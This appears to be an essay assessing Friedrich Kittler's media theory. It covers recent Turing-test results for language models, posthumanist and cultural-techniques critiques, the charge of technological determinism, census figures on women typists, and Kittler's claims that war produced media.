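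Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added an experiment with 205 new participants and a fixed fifteen minutes. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports results of 59 per cent for the newer GPT-5, 56 per cent for LLaMa and 17 per cent for ELIZA. The extra time helped people to spot ELIZA but not to identify the two language models reliably.

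Kittler's argument does not depend on this result, because he thought typescript had already settled the matter, but the experiment suggests that he was wrong about that. ELIZA's messages also reached the judges as typescript, and most judges recognised that they came from a machine. Typing had removed the voice and the handwriting but left many other traces of the writer. The most common reasons judges gave concerned linguistic style, such as a typo, while only 12 per cent of games included questions testing knowledge and reasoning. Kittler had written that typewriters "do not store individuals", but people looked for an individual in the typing and often thought they had found one.

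They were often looking at GPT-4.5, which partly restores Kittler's point, because a machine could produce on request the personal traces that had survived the keyboard. Bergen draws a smaller conclusion in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Whether the models pass or fail, the result could not tell us if media made the human being in the first place, since imitating human traits does not explain how people came to have them.

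### Do data need bodies?

N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar, begins *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with the Turing test because she thinks it helped to separate intelligence from the body. She objects that information always exists in some material form, and that the people at the terminals still have bodies even when the rules of the test hide them. Kittler can easily accept the first point, since he spent much of his career telling humanists to look at hardware. The second is more awkward for him, since it implies that so-called Man only seems to disappear because the judge can't see the people at the terminals.

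Mark Hansen's *New Philosophy for New Media* (2004) challenges the forecast about fibre. Hansen reasons that if digital data are neither sound nor image in themselves, a living body has to turn them into one or the other by selecting and framing what it perceives. On this view, digitisation makes the body more important, because the film strip and the record groove no longer fix what form the data will take. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, quotes a later passage in which Hansen describes technical logics that, for Kittler, are "only contingently and impermanently synchronized" with human perception. Hansen wants a media theory that studies both these logics and human experience.

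In his dialogue with van den Oever, Winthrop-Young points out that computers send each other encodings, not images, and produce images only when a person has to look at something. Kittler could therefore agree with Hansen that images exist only for bodies, but reply that a growing share of data never becomes an image. For example, camera data can make a car brake for a pedestrian without anyone seeing the data as a picture. Still, the designers chose what the car should brake for, and the braking matters because the pedestrian has a body. Hansen seems right about images and meaning, but Kittler seems right that data can have effects without becoming an image or meaning anything to anyone.

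Posthumanists raise a further objection, which Winthrop-Young sets out in the journal issue that Fliethmann introduced. They reject the idea of a self-contained human being but do not think that machines recently abolished such a being. Drawing on French thinkers such as André Leroi-Gourhan and Bernard Stiegler, they hold that humans and tools have evolved together since the first stone choppers, so there was never a complete human who then picked up a tool. If they are right, the machines that took over human functions around 1880 continued a very old process, and no self-contained Man came to an end.

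Kittler could reply that he never believed in such a being either, which is why he wrote "so-called". On this reading, only a belief ended, one that had depended on people putting their inner lives into handwriting and finding other people's in books. The reply works, but it reduces his break to a change in how literate Europeans understood themselves. Winthrop-Young describes a different answer, which Kittler took from Heidegger in his later work. It holds that what matters is how human beings relate to Being, and that even the subtlest posthumanist is still preoccupied with the human. Posthumanists can answer that Heidegger reserved this relation for humans and denied it to animals, so Kittler ends up defending an old human privilege. His later position is also hard to reconcile with his claim in 1986 that people and computers are both "run by programs".

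### "Artificial intelligences" in 1985 and 2026

The preface, dated September 1985, has one remark about AI. Kittler writes that data once stored in books, records and films are vanishing into black boxes, which he calls "artificial intelligences" and imagines bidding us farewell on their way to "nameless high commands". He was thinking of secret military computers whose numbers no outsider could read. The remark now looks half right. The language models in Jones and Bergen's experiment talked with the public, often in slang, so they have not left us, but their internal workings are still numbers that a literary scholar cannot read.

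Alex Reid, a professor of digital rhetoric, takes the title of his October 2026 talk, *there is no 'AI' software* (Reid, 2026), from Kittler's essay "There Is No Software", which argues that programs are nothing but states of hardware. Kittler also writes there that "nobody writes anymore", because by the early 1990s engineers could design chips only with the help of other computers. Reid extends this to AI companies that describe their models as improving themselves, and suggests that one could equally say the systems are "calculating new machine states". He also asks listeners to stop thinking of the model as the whole of AI. Other software prepares a user's words before the model receives them, runs searches or code when the model's output calls for it, and formats the answer. All of this depends on power grids and on data centres, which Reid calls a new writing system.

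This is a useful corrective to talk of a single thinking entity, but it doesn't fully explain improvement, because a crash is also a new machine state. We need some standard for a model's output to tell a better model from a worse one, so Reid looks at how people come to treat that output as intelligent and trustworthy. This brings back the human user, whom Kittler had excluded, as the person who decides whether an answer is good.

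In *Vector Theory*, Berry (2026) doubts that Kittler's tools still fit, arguing that media theory from McLuhan to Kittler belongs to a symbolic regime now giving way to one with "no code to parse", only an opaque geometry of weighted connections. This is a problem for Kittler's claim that computing turned the world of the symbolic into the world of the machine. A language model's weights are still finite strings of digits on a machine of Turing's type, so the claim still holds as a description of the hardware. But Kittler had promised that people who could read the circuits would recognise their situation, and reading those digits explains very little about what text the model will produce.

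Of the three papers, Hua's on typing uses Kittler most carefully. Hua argues that people typed at work mainly because computers needed structured text, and that AI which understands speech will remove this need. Hua predicts that specialists will keep using keyboards but offices will stop assuming that everyone does, and that most of the human work will then be checking what the machine has written. Hua draws on Kittler's history of how the typewriter changed what writing could be, but rejects his view that human agency is only a product of media.

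Hua raises the obvious Kittlerian objection himself, that the human checker who keeps his authority through every change of media sounds very much like so-called Man. He first says that the power of judgment does not come from any particular media system. In response to the objection, he narrows his position, saying that media shape human agency but do not account for all of it, and that no machine output becomes an institutional record until a human can answer for it. He admits that such rules of accountability are themselves historical. A follower of Kittler could therefore say that the responsible human is just another role that a system of records has created. That may be true, but a person in that role can still refuse to sign the record.

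## Reception, and whether media do determine our situation

In the journal issue that Fliethmann introduced, Winthrop-Young explains why Kittler's first English-speaking readers were scholars of American literature rather than Germanists. When Stanford published *Discourse Networks* in 1990 and *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* in 1999, German departments in North America were losing interest in theory from Germany. They had turned to identity, memory and the Holocaust, and few of their members were interested in circuits. Critics such as John Johnston and Joseph Tabbi, who studied how modern writers respond to other media, found Kittler more useful. They read the 1999 translation and the second half of *Discourse Networks*, which covers the same decades, and mostly ignored his earlier work on Goethe, Schiller and Hoffmann.

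This selection affected his reputation, because without the skipped work on mothers, ministries and writing lessons, Kittler seems to explain everything by machines. Bruce Clarke, a sympathetic early reviewer, joked in Electronic Book Review that he himself seemed to have become posthuman, but that "Kittler's work reassures me that I had no choice in the matter". Other Americans used Kittler's analyses without accepting his conclusions. Michael Wutz, who translated the book with Winthrop-Young, rejected the claim that literature after Edison could only retreat into esoteric form or supply scripts for films.

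British interest came later. The journal Theory, Culture & Society published the first special issue on Kittler in 2006, and the Tate hosted the first conference on him in 2008. By then he had come to represent a national school. In 1999 an American journal's issue on "German media studies" had contained nothing by him, and its editor had complained of his "gloomy rantings", but in 2007 another journal presented him as the founder of "German media theory".

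Winthrop-Young gives much of the credit for this label to the Dutch critic Geert Lovink, who was already explaining Kittler's history of writing to English readers in Mediamatic magazine (Lovink (1989)). Lovink had a wider field in mind, including systems theory and cognitive approaches, but those had few followers in English-speaking media studies. Kittler was the only German poststructuralist media theorist whose books many people could read in English, so the label stuck to him, to the dismay of many of his German colleagues.

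### The charge of determinism

Robert Holub, an American Germanist, criticised Kittler on political grounds in 1992, before most English readers had heard of Kittler. He admired the scholarship but compared Kittler unfavourably with the philosopher Manfred Frank. Frank held that some part of the individual escapes the structures around it, which gave him a basis for criticising politics. Kittler recognised no such part, and Holub thought this left him only "a helpless and cynical political gesture".

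Holub's argument counts heavily against the strong reading of Kittler's opening sentence, on which media cause what happens. To criticise an arrangement is to suppose that it could be different and that somebody could change it. But if media decide what people can think, a complaint about media is just another product of media. The argument counts less against the weak reading, on which media only set limits, because people can still argue about what to do within those limits.

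Other critics call Kittler a technological determinist, meaning he treats technology, more than human choice or social forces, as the cause of historical change. They object partly that he seldom says much about who pays for a machine, who decides who may use it, and who works at it for wages. Even his defender Winthrop-Young, in the dialogue with van den Oever, says that Kittler neglects class.

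Kittler would not have been embarrassed by the objection that his theory lacks a political programme. According to Winthrop-Young's *Kittler and the Media*, he thought such programmes relied on naive ideas about media, and that people who try to direct media towards good ends overlook how much media shape them. David Wellbery's foreword to *Discourse Networks* defends Kittler more sympathetically, finding compassion in his attention to people who suffered under their culture's systems of writing, such as Schreber and Nietzsche. This defence may answer the charge that Kittler is cynical, but it doesn't answer the charge that his theory leaves people helpless.

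Winthrop-Young and van den Oever also discuss the word "technodeterminism", which Winthrop-Young regards as a device of intellectual dishonesty because critics feel free to stop reading anyone they have applied it to. He adds that people overlook how much of *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* consists of literature. He is right that a label is no substitute for an argument, but the amount of literature doesn't show that the book isn't determinist. Kittler may be quoting his frightened novelists as people whom the machines had already affected.

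Peter Krapp, writing in the issue that Fliethmann introduced, gives better evidence for the defence. He describes a 1989 essay in which Kittler proposed teaching programming alongside reading and writing, so that students would learn more than how to use Microsoft Word. Kittler must therefore have believed that teachers can choose what to teach. Krapp also recounts Kittler's argument that Schiller, in his play *Don Carlos*, was copying the rules in his school's own programme of 1770, although readers have taken the play as a protest against the ruler who founded the school. In this interpretation an institution shapes the text, without any new machine. That helps to clear Kittler of *technological* determinism, though it leaves Schiller very little freedom.

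### Cultural techniques

Some of Kittler's successors in Germany kept his attention to technology but started from practices rather than machines. In *Bernard Geoghegan on Kittler and Cultural Techniques*, a video from Theory, Culture & Society, Geoghegan dates this turn to the early 2000s. Its key term is *Kulturtechniken*, or cultural techniques, meaning basic practices such as reading, writing and counting, together with the tools people use for them. Siegert, in *Cultural Techniques*, traces the word to nineteenth-century agriculture and says that the modern concept grew out of Kittler's kind of media theory and was also a reaction against it.

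Kittler contributed to this revision. Koch and Koehler (2013), in *Das kulturtechnische Apriori Friedrich Kittlers*, report Erhard Schüttpelz's view that Kittler himself took the term "cultural technique" from education, where it referred to the skills a person needs to take part in society's communication. His late work on the Greek alphabet also treats notation as a cultural technique.

The philosopher Sybille Krämer uses written arithmetic as an example. To add 47 and 38, a child adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds 1, 4 and 3 to get 85. The procedure depends on numerals whose value changes with their place, so it would not work with XLVII and XXXVIII. It also depends on teachers and practice, since the numerals don't help someone who has never learned to carry. Merchants who wanted quick sums also had a reason to adopt the new numerals. It would therefore be odd to ask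 whether the tool determined the practice or the practice determined the tool.

This approach describes such cases better than Kittler's opening sentence does, and it brings the teachers and merchants back into the account. But it can also make historians complacent. Siegert and Krämer have shown that Kittler's question is too simple, but the question remains. Even if tools and practices always shape each other, a historian still has to say how much each contributed in a particular case and what would have happened without the tool.

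### Women typists

Kittler claims in his typewriter chapter that the machine "inverts the gender of writing", and we can check this claim against numbers. Writing had been men's work, and male clerks took pride in their trained handwriting. The typewriter made that training worthless, and women, who had less to lose, took up the machine. In English, "typewriter" came to mean both the machine and the woman who operated it. As evidence, Kittler prints United States census figures for stenographers and typists from 1870 to 1930.

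Women's share of stenography and typing jobs rose very steeply. Hoke's *The Woman and the Typewriter* also counts seven women among 154 stenographers in 1870. By 1900 there were 112,600 stenographers and typists, according to the magazine *Cabinet*, and about three quarters of them were women. Office Museum's *Early Clerical Workers* gives women's share of all clerical workers, including bookkeepers and ordinary clerks, which allows a useful comparison.

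| Year | Women among stenographers and typists | Women among all clerical workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 1880 | 40% | 4.4% |
| 1890 | 63.8% | 19% |
| 1900 | 76.7% | 30% |
| 1930 | over 95% | 53% |

In *Woman's Place is at the Typewriter* (1982), the sociologist Margery Davies argues that the typewriter did not cause this change. After the Civil War, American firms grew and merged, and they needed many more literate workers to write letters and keep records. More girls than boys were finishing high school, and educated men had better prospects as managers or professionals. The number of lawyers, for example, rose from 40,736 in 1870 to 114,640 in 1900, and over 99 per cent of them were still men. Employers also paid women less. In the 1860s, before the Remington typewriter went on sale, one New York merchant reportedly replaced a bookkeeper on $1,800 a year with a woman on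 $500.

The wages attracted women too. Hoke reports that at the end of the century typists and stenographers in north-eastern cities earned $6 to $15 a week, while factory work paid women $1.50 to $8.

Davies gives the typewriter a smaller part. Because it was new, nobody thought of it as a man's machine, and this made it easier for women to enter offices. Her best evidence is that women's share rose in jobs that had little to do with typing. Among bookkeepers, cashiers and accountants it went from under 6 per cent in 1880 to 29 per cent in 1900. The totals support her as well. In 1900 about 86,000 women were stenographers or typists, out of 214,000 women in clerical work, so roughly 60 per cent of women clerical workers were doing something else. (The appendix to *Woman's Place is at the Typewriter* warns that some of the census figures are estimates, so the earliest percentages shouldn't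 carry much weight.)

Still, 76.7 per cent is much higher than 29 per cent, and office growth and cheap labour affected bookkeeping as much as typing, so something about typing itself attracted women or kept men away. Davies says it was the newness of the job, and Kittler says it was what the machine did to handwriting. Filing could help decide between these explanations, because it was also a new job but needed no typewriter. If women took over filing as quickly as typing, newness would be enough to explain both. Hoke takes a position in between and calls the typewriter a catalyst. He thinks women would probably have entered offices eventually without it, and that the machine would have gone largely unnoticed if businesses had not needed it.

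Other countries offer a further test. Britain had barely a thousand women in offices in 1870 and 125,000 in 1911, according to the BBC's *The arrival of women in the office*. This matches the American pattern but can't explain it, since British firms were growing and buying typewriters at the same time. Places where the machine arrived under different rules about who could work would be more useful. In India most typists were men for decades, though their machines were the same, which is hard to explain if the typewriter itself inverts the gender of writing. Gardey, in *Culture of Gender, and Culture of Technology*, has studied how office machines in France came to be associated with men or women between 1890 and 1930.

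So the strong reading of Kittler's opening sentence fails for women's employment, but the weak one holds, because the typewriter created a job that men had not already claimed. But Kittler's claim was also about writing, which the census can't measure. Gardey, in *Mechanizing Writing*, credits the Sholes typewriter with opening a market that permanently changed how administrators produced texts. A man who dictates a letter to a woman at a keyboard writes differently from a man alone with a pen, whatever brought her to the office.

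Even here Kittler exaggerates how male writing was before the typewriter. In his account of the years around 1800, women inspire men's books and read them but hardly ever write. Winthrop-Young objects that many women did write, and that Kittler mistook later critics' silence about them for their absence. If so, the typewriter changed the roles of men and women in writing less than Kittler claims.

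### Does war produce media?

Kittler's claims about war go further than his claims about typists. In *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* he says that storage machines developed from the American Civil War onwards, radio and television from the First World War, and computers from the Second. On the cover of *Operation Valhalla* (2021), a collection of Kittler's writings on war, Siegert recalls a shorter version in which recording, transmitting and processing correspond to trenches, blitz and Ronald Reagan's Star Wars programme. The shorter version can't be right as a history of inventions, because Edison's phonograph predates the trenches of 1914 by 37 years.

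Winthrop-Young examined why war dominates Kittler's theory in "Drill and Distraction in the Yellow Submarine" (2002), and he drew on that essay in *Kittler and the Media*. "Drill" and "distraction" fit Kittler's view that entertainment distracts people while drilling their ears and reflexes for the next war. In his introduction to *Operation Valhalla*, Winthrop-Young separates two ideas that Kittler tends to conflate. One is that war comes first and produces media. The other is that media come first and make wars possible, or even, as *Anders Engberg-Pedersen reviews Operation Valhalla* puts it, that war may be the inherent goal of media technologies. Evidence for one idea is not automatically evidence for the other, since an army can use the telephone without having invented it.

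The phonograph gives the first idea little support. Edison came to it through his work on the telegraph and telephone. Armies had used telegraphs in the Civil War, but so had railways and newspapers. Cros had no military purpose for his design either.

The typewriter looks like a better case for Kittler because Remington made guns. He calls the machine a "discursive machine gun", and the comparison has some basis, since making guns and typewriters took the same skill in producing small metal parts that fit together exactly. But Hoke describes a more domestic history. Sholes was a printer, and his promoter James Densmore had tried to manufacture the machine in Chicago and Milwaukee before going to Remington. Remington also made sewing machines, and the chief mechanic of that department helped redesign the typewriter. The first model sat on a sewing-machine base, with a foot treadle to return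 the carriage. Its promoters called it a "literary piano" and expected novelists and poets to buy it.

War may have helped give Remington its factory and skilled workers, but it doesn't explain the invention of the typewriter or the later demand from offices. Malling-Hansen developed his typewriter while running a school for the deaf, and several American firms that did not make guns were selling typewriters by the 1880s.

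Kittler has a better case with the computer, though he damaged it with a mistake. He wrongly wrote that the Z4, a computer built by the German engineer Konrad Zuse, had helped design the V2 rockets at Mittelbau-Dora, a concentration camp where prisoners assembled them. Zuse's team kept the machine away from the camp and hid it in southern Germany. Thorsten Ries, in a review of *Operation Valhalla*, accepts this correction but thinks Winthrop-Young makes the error look worse than it was. Zuse had worked on guided bombs, which kept him from being sent to the front, and he used forced labourers to build the Z4. He first ran it at an aerodynamics research institute. But the regime showed little interest in his computers, and he had begun building them before the war in his parents' flat.

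Elsewhere the military connection was direct, though war did far more to get computers built than to get them invented. British codebreakers ordered the Colossus machines, and the United States Army paid for ENIAC to calculate the paths of shells, but Turing's 1936 paper was about a problem in logic.

Ries also repeats a more serious criticism, that Kittler wrote about the rockets without dealing with the connection between the Holocaust and the camp that produced them. The omission fits his theory that real wars take place between media, which has no obvious place for prisoners. Engberg-Pedersen finds a partial exception in a 1999 lecture, where Kittler defined war as the production of "various manners of death".

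The thesis is also hard to test. In an essay on the German motorways, Kittler concluded that "Peace is the continuation of war with the same means of transportation." If peace is a form of war, every invention is a wartime invention and nothing could count against him. To make the thesis worth arguing about, a defender has to specify which invention needed which army, and for what.

Packer and Reeves (2025), in *Pulp to Plutonium*, defend a more careful version, in which war and media shape each other through the materials both require. Before the American Civil War, papermakers used mostly cotton and linen rags. The Union blockade cut off Southern cotton, paper prices doubled by the end of 1862, and Northern mills began looking for substitutes, which led them to wood pulp. Armies needed the paper for orders, muster rolls and rifle cartridges. The war clearly changed papermaking, but inventors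 in Europe had been making paper from ground wood since the 1840s, so even in this case the war seems to have sped up a development rather than started it.

Kittler's strongest example is radio. Marconi had sold wireless sets to ships before 1914, but the First World War brought mass production of valves and trained thousands of operators. Kittler tells how Hans Bredow, a German engineer, used an army transmitter in 1917 to play records and read out newspapers to soldiers at the front, until a superior officer forbade this "abuse of army equipment". Kittler then described entertainment in general with the same phrase. The army had assembled the equipment and the people before radio had a public audience, so a limited causal claim still holds.

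Neither radio technology nor the First World War can explain why countries organised broadcasting differently after the war. The United States, Britain and Germany had all fought, and they had much the same technology. But in the United States private companies ran stations and soon paid for them with advertising, while Britain gave one broadcaster a monopoly and charged listeners a licence fee, and in Germany the Post Office kept control. To find out how much the war mattered to broadcasting at all, a historian would have to look at countries that stayed out of it. In the neutral Netherlands, an engineer in The Hague was broadcasting regular concerts by the end of 1919. Even this case doesn't fully isolate the war's effect, because he could build on advances in valves that the warring armies had paid for.
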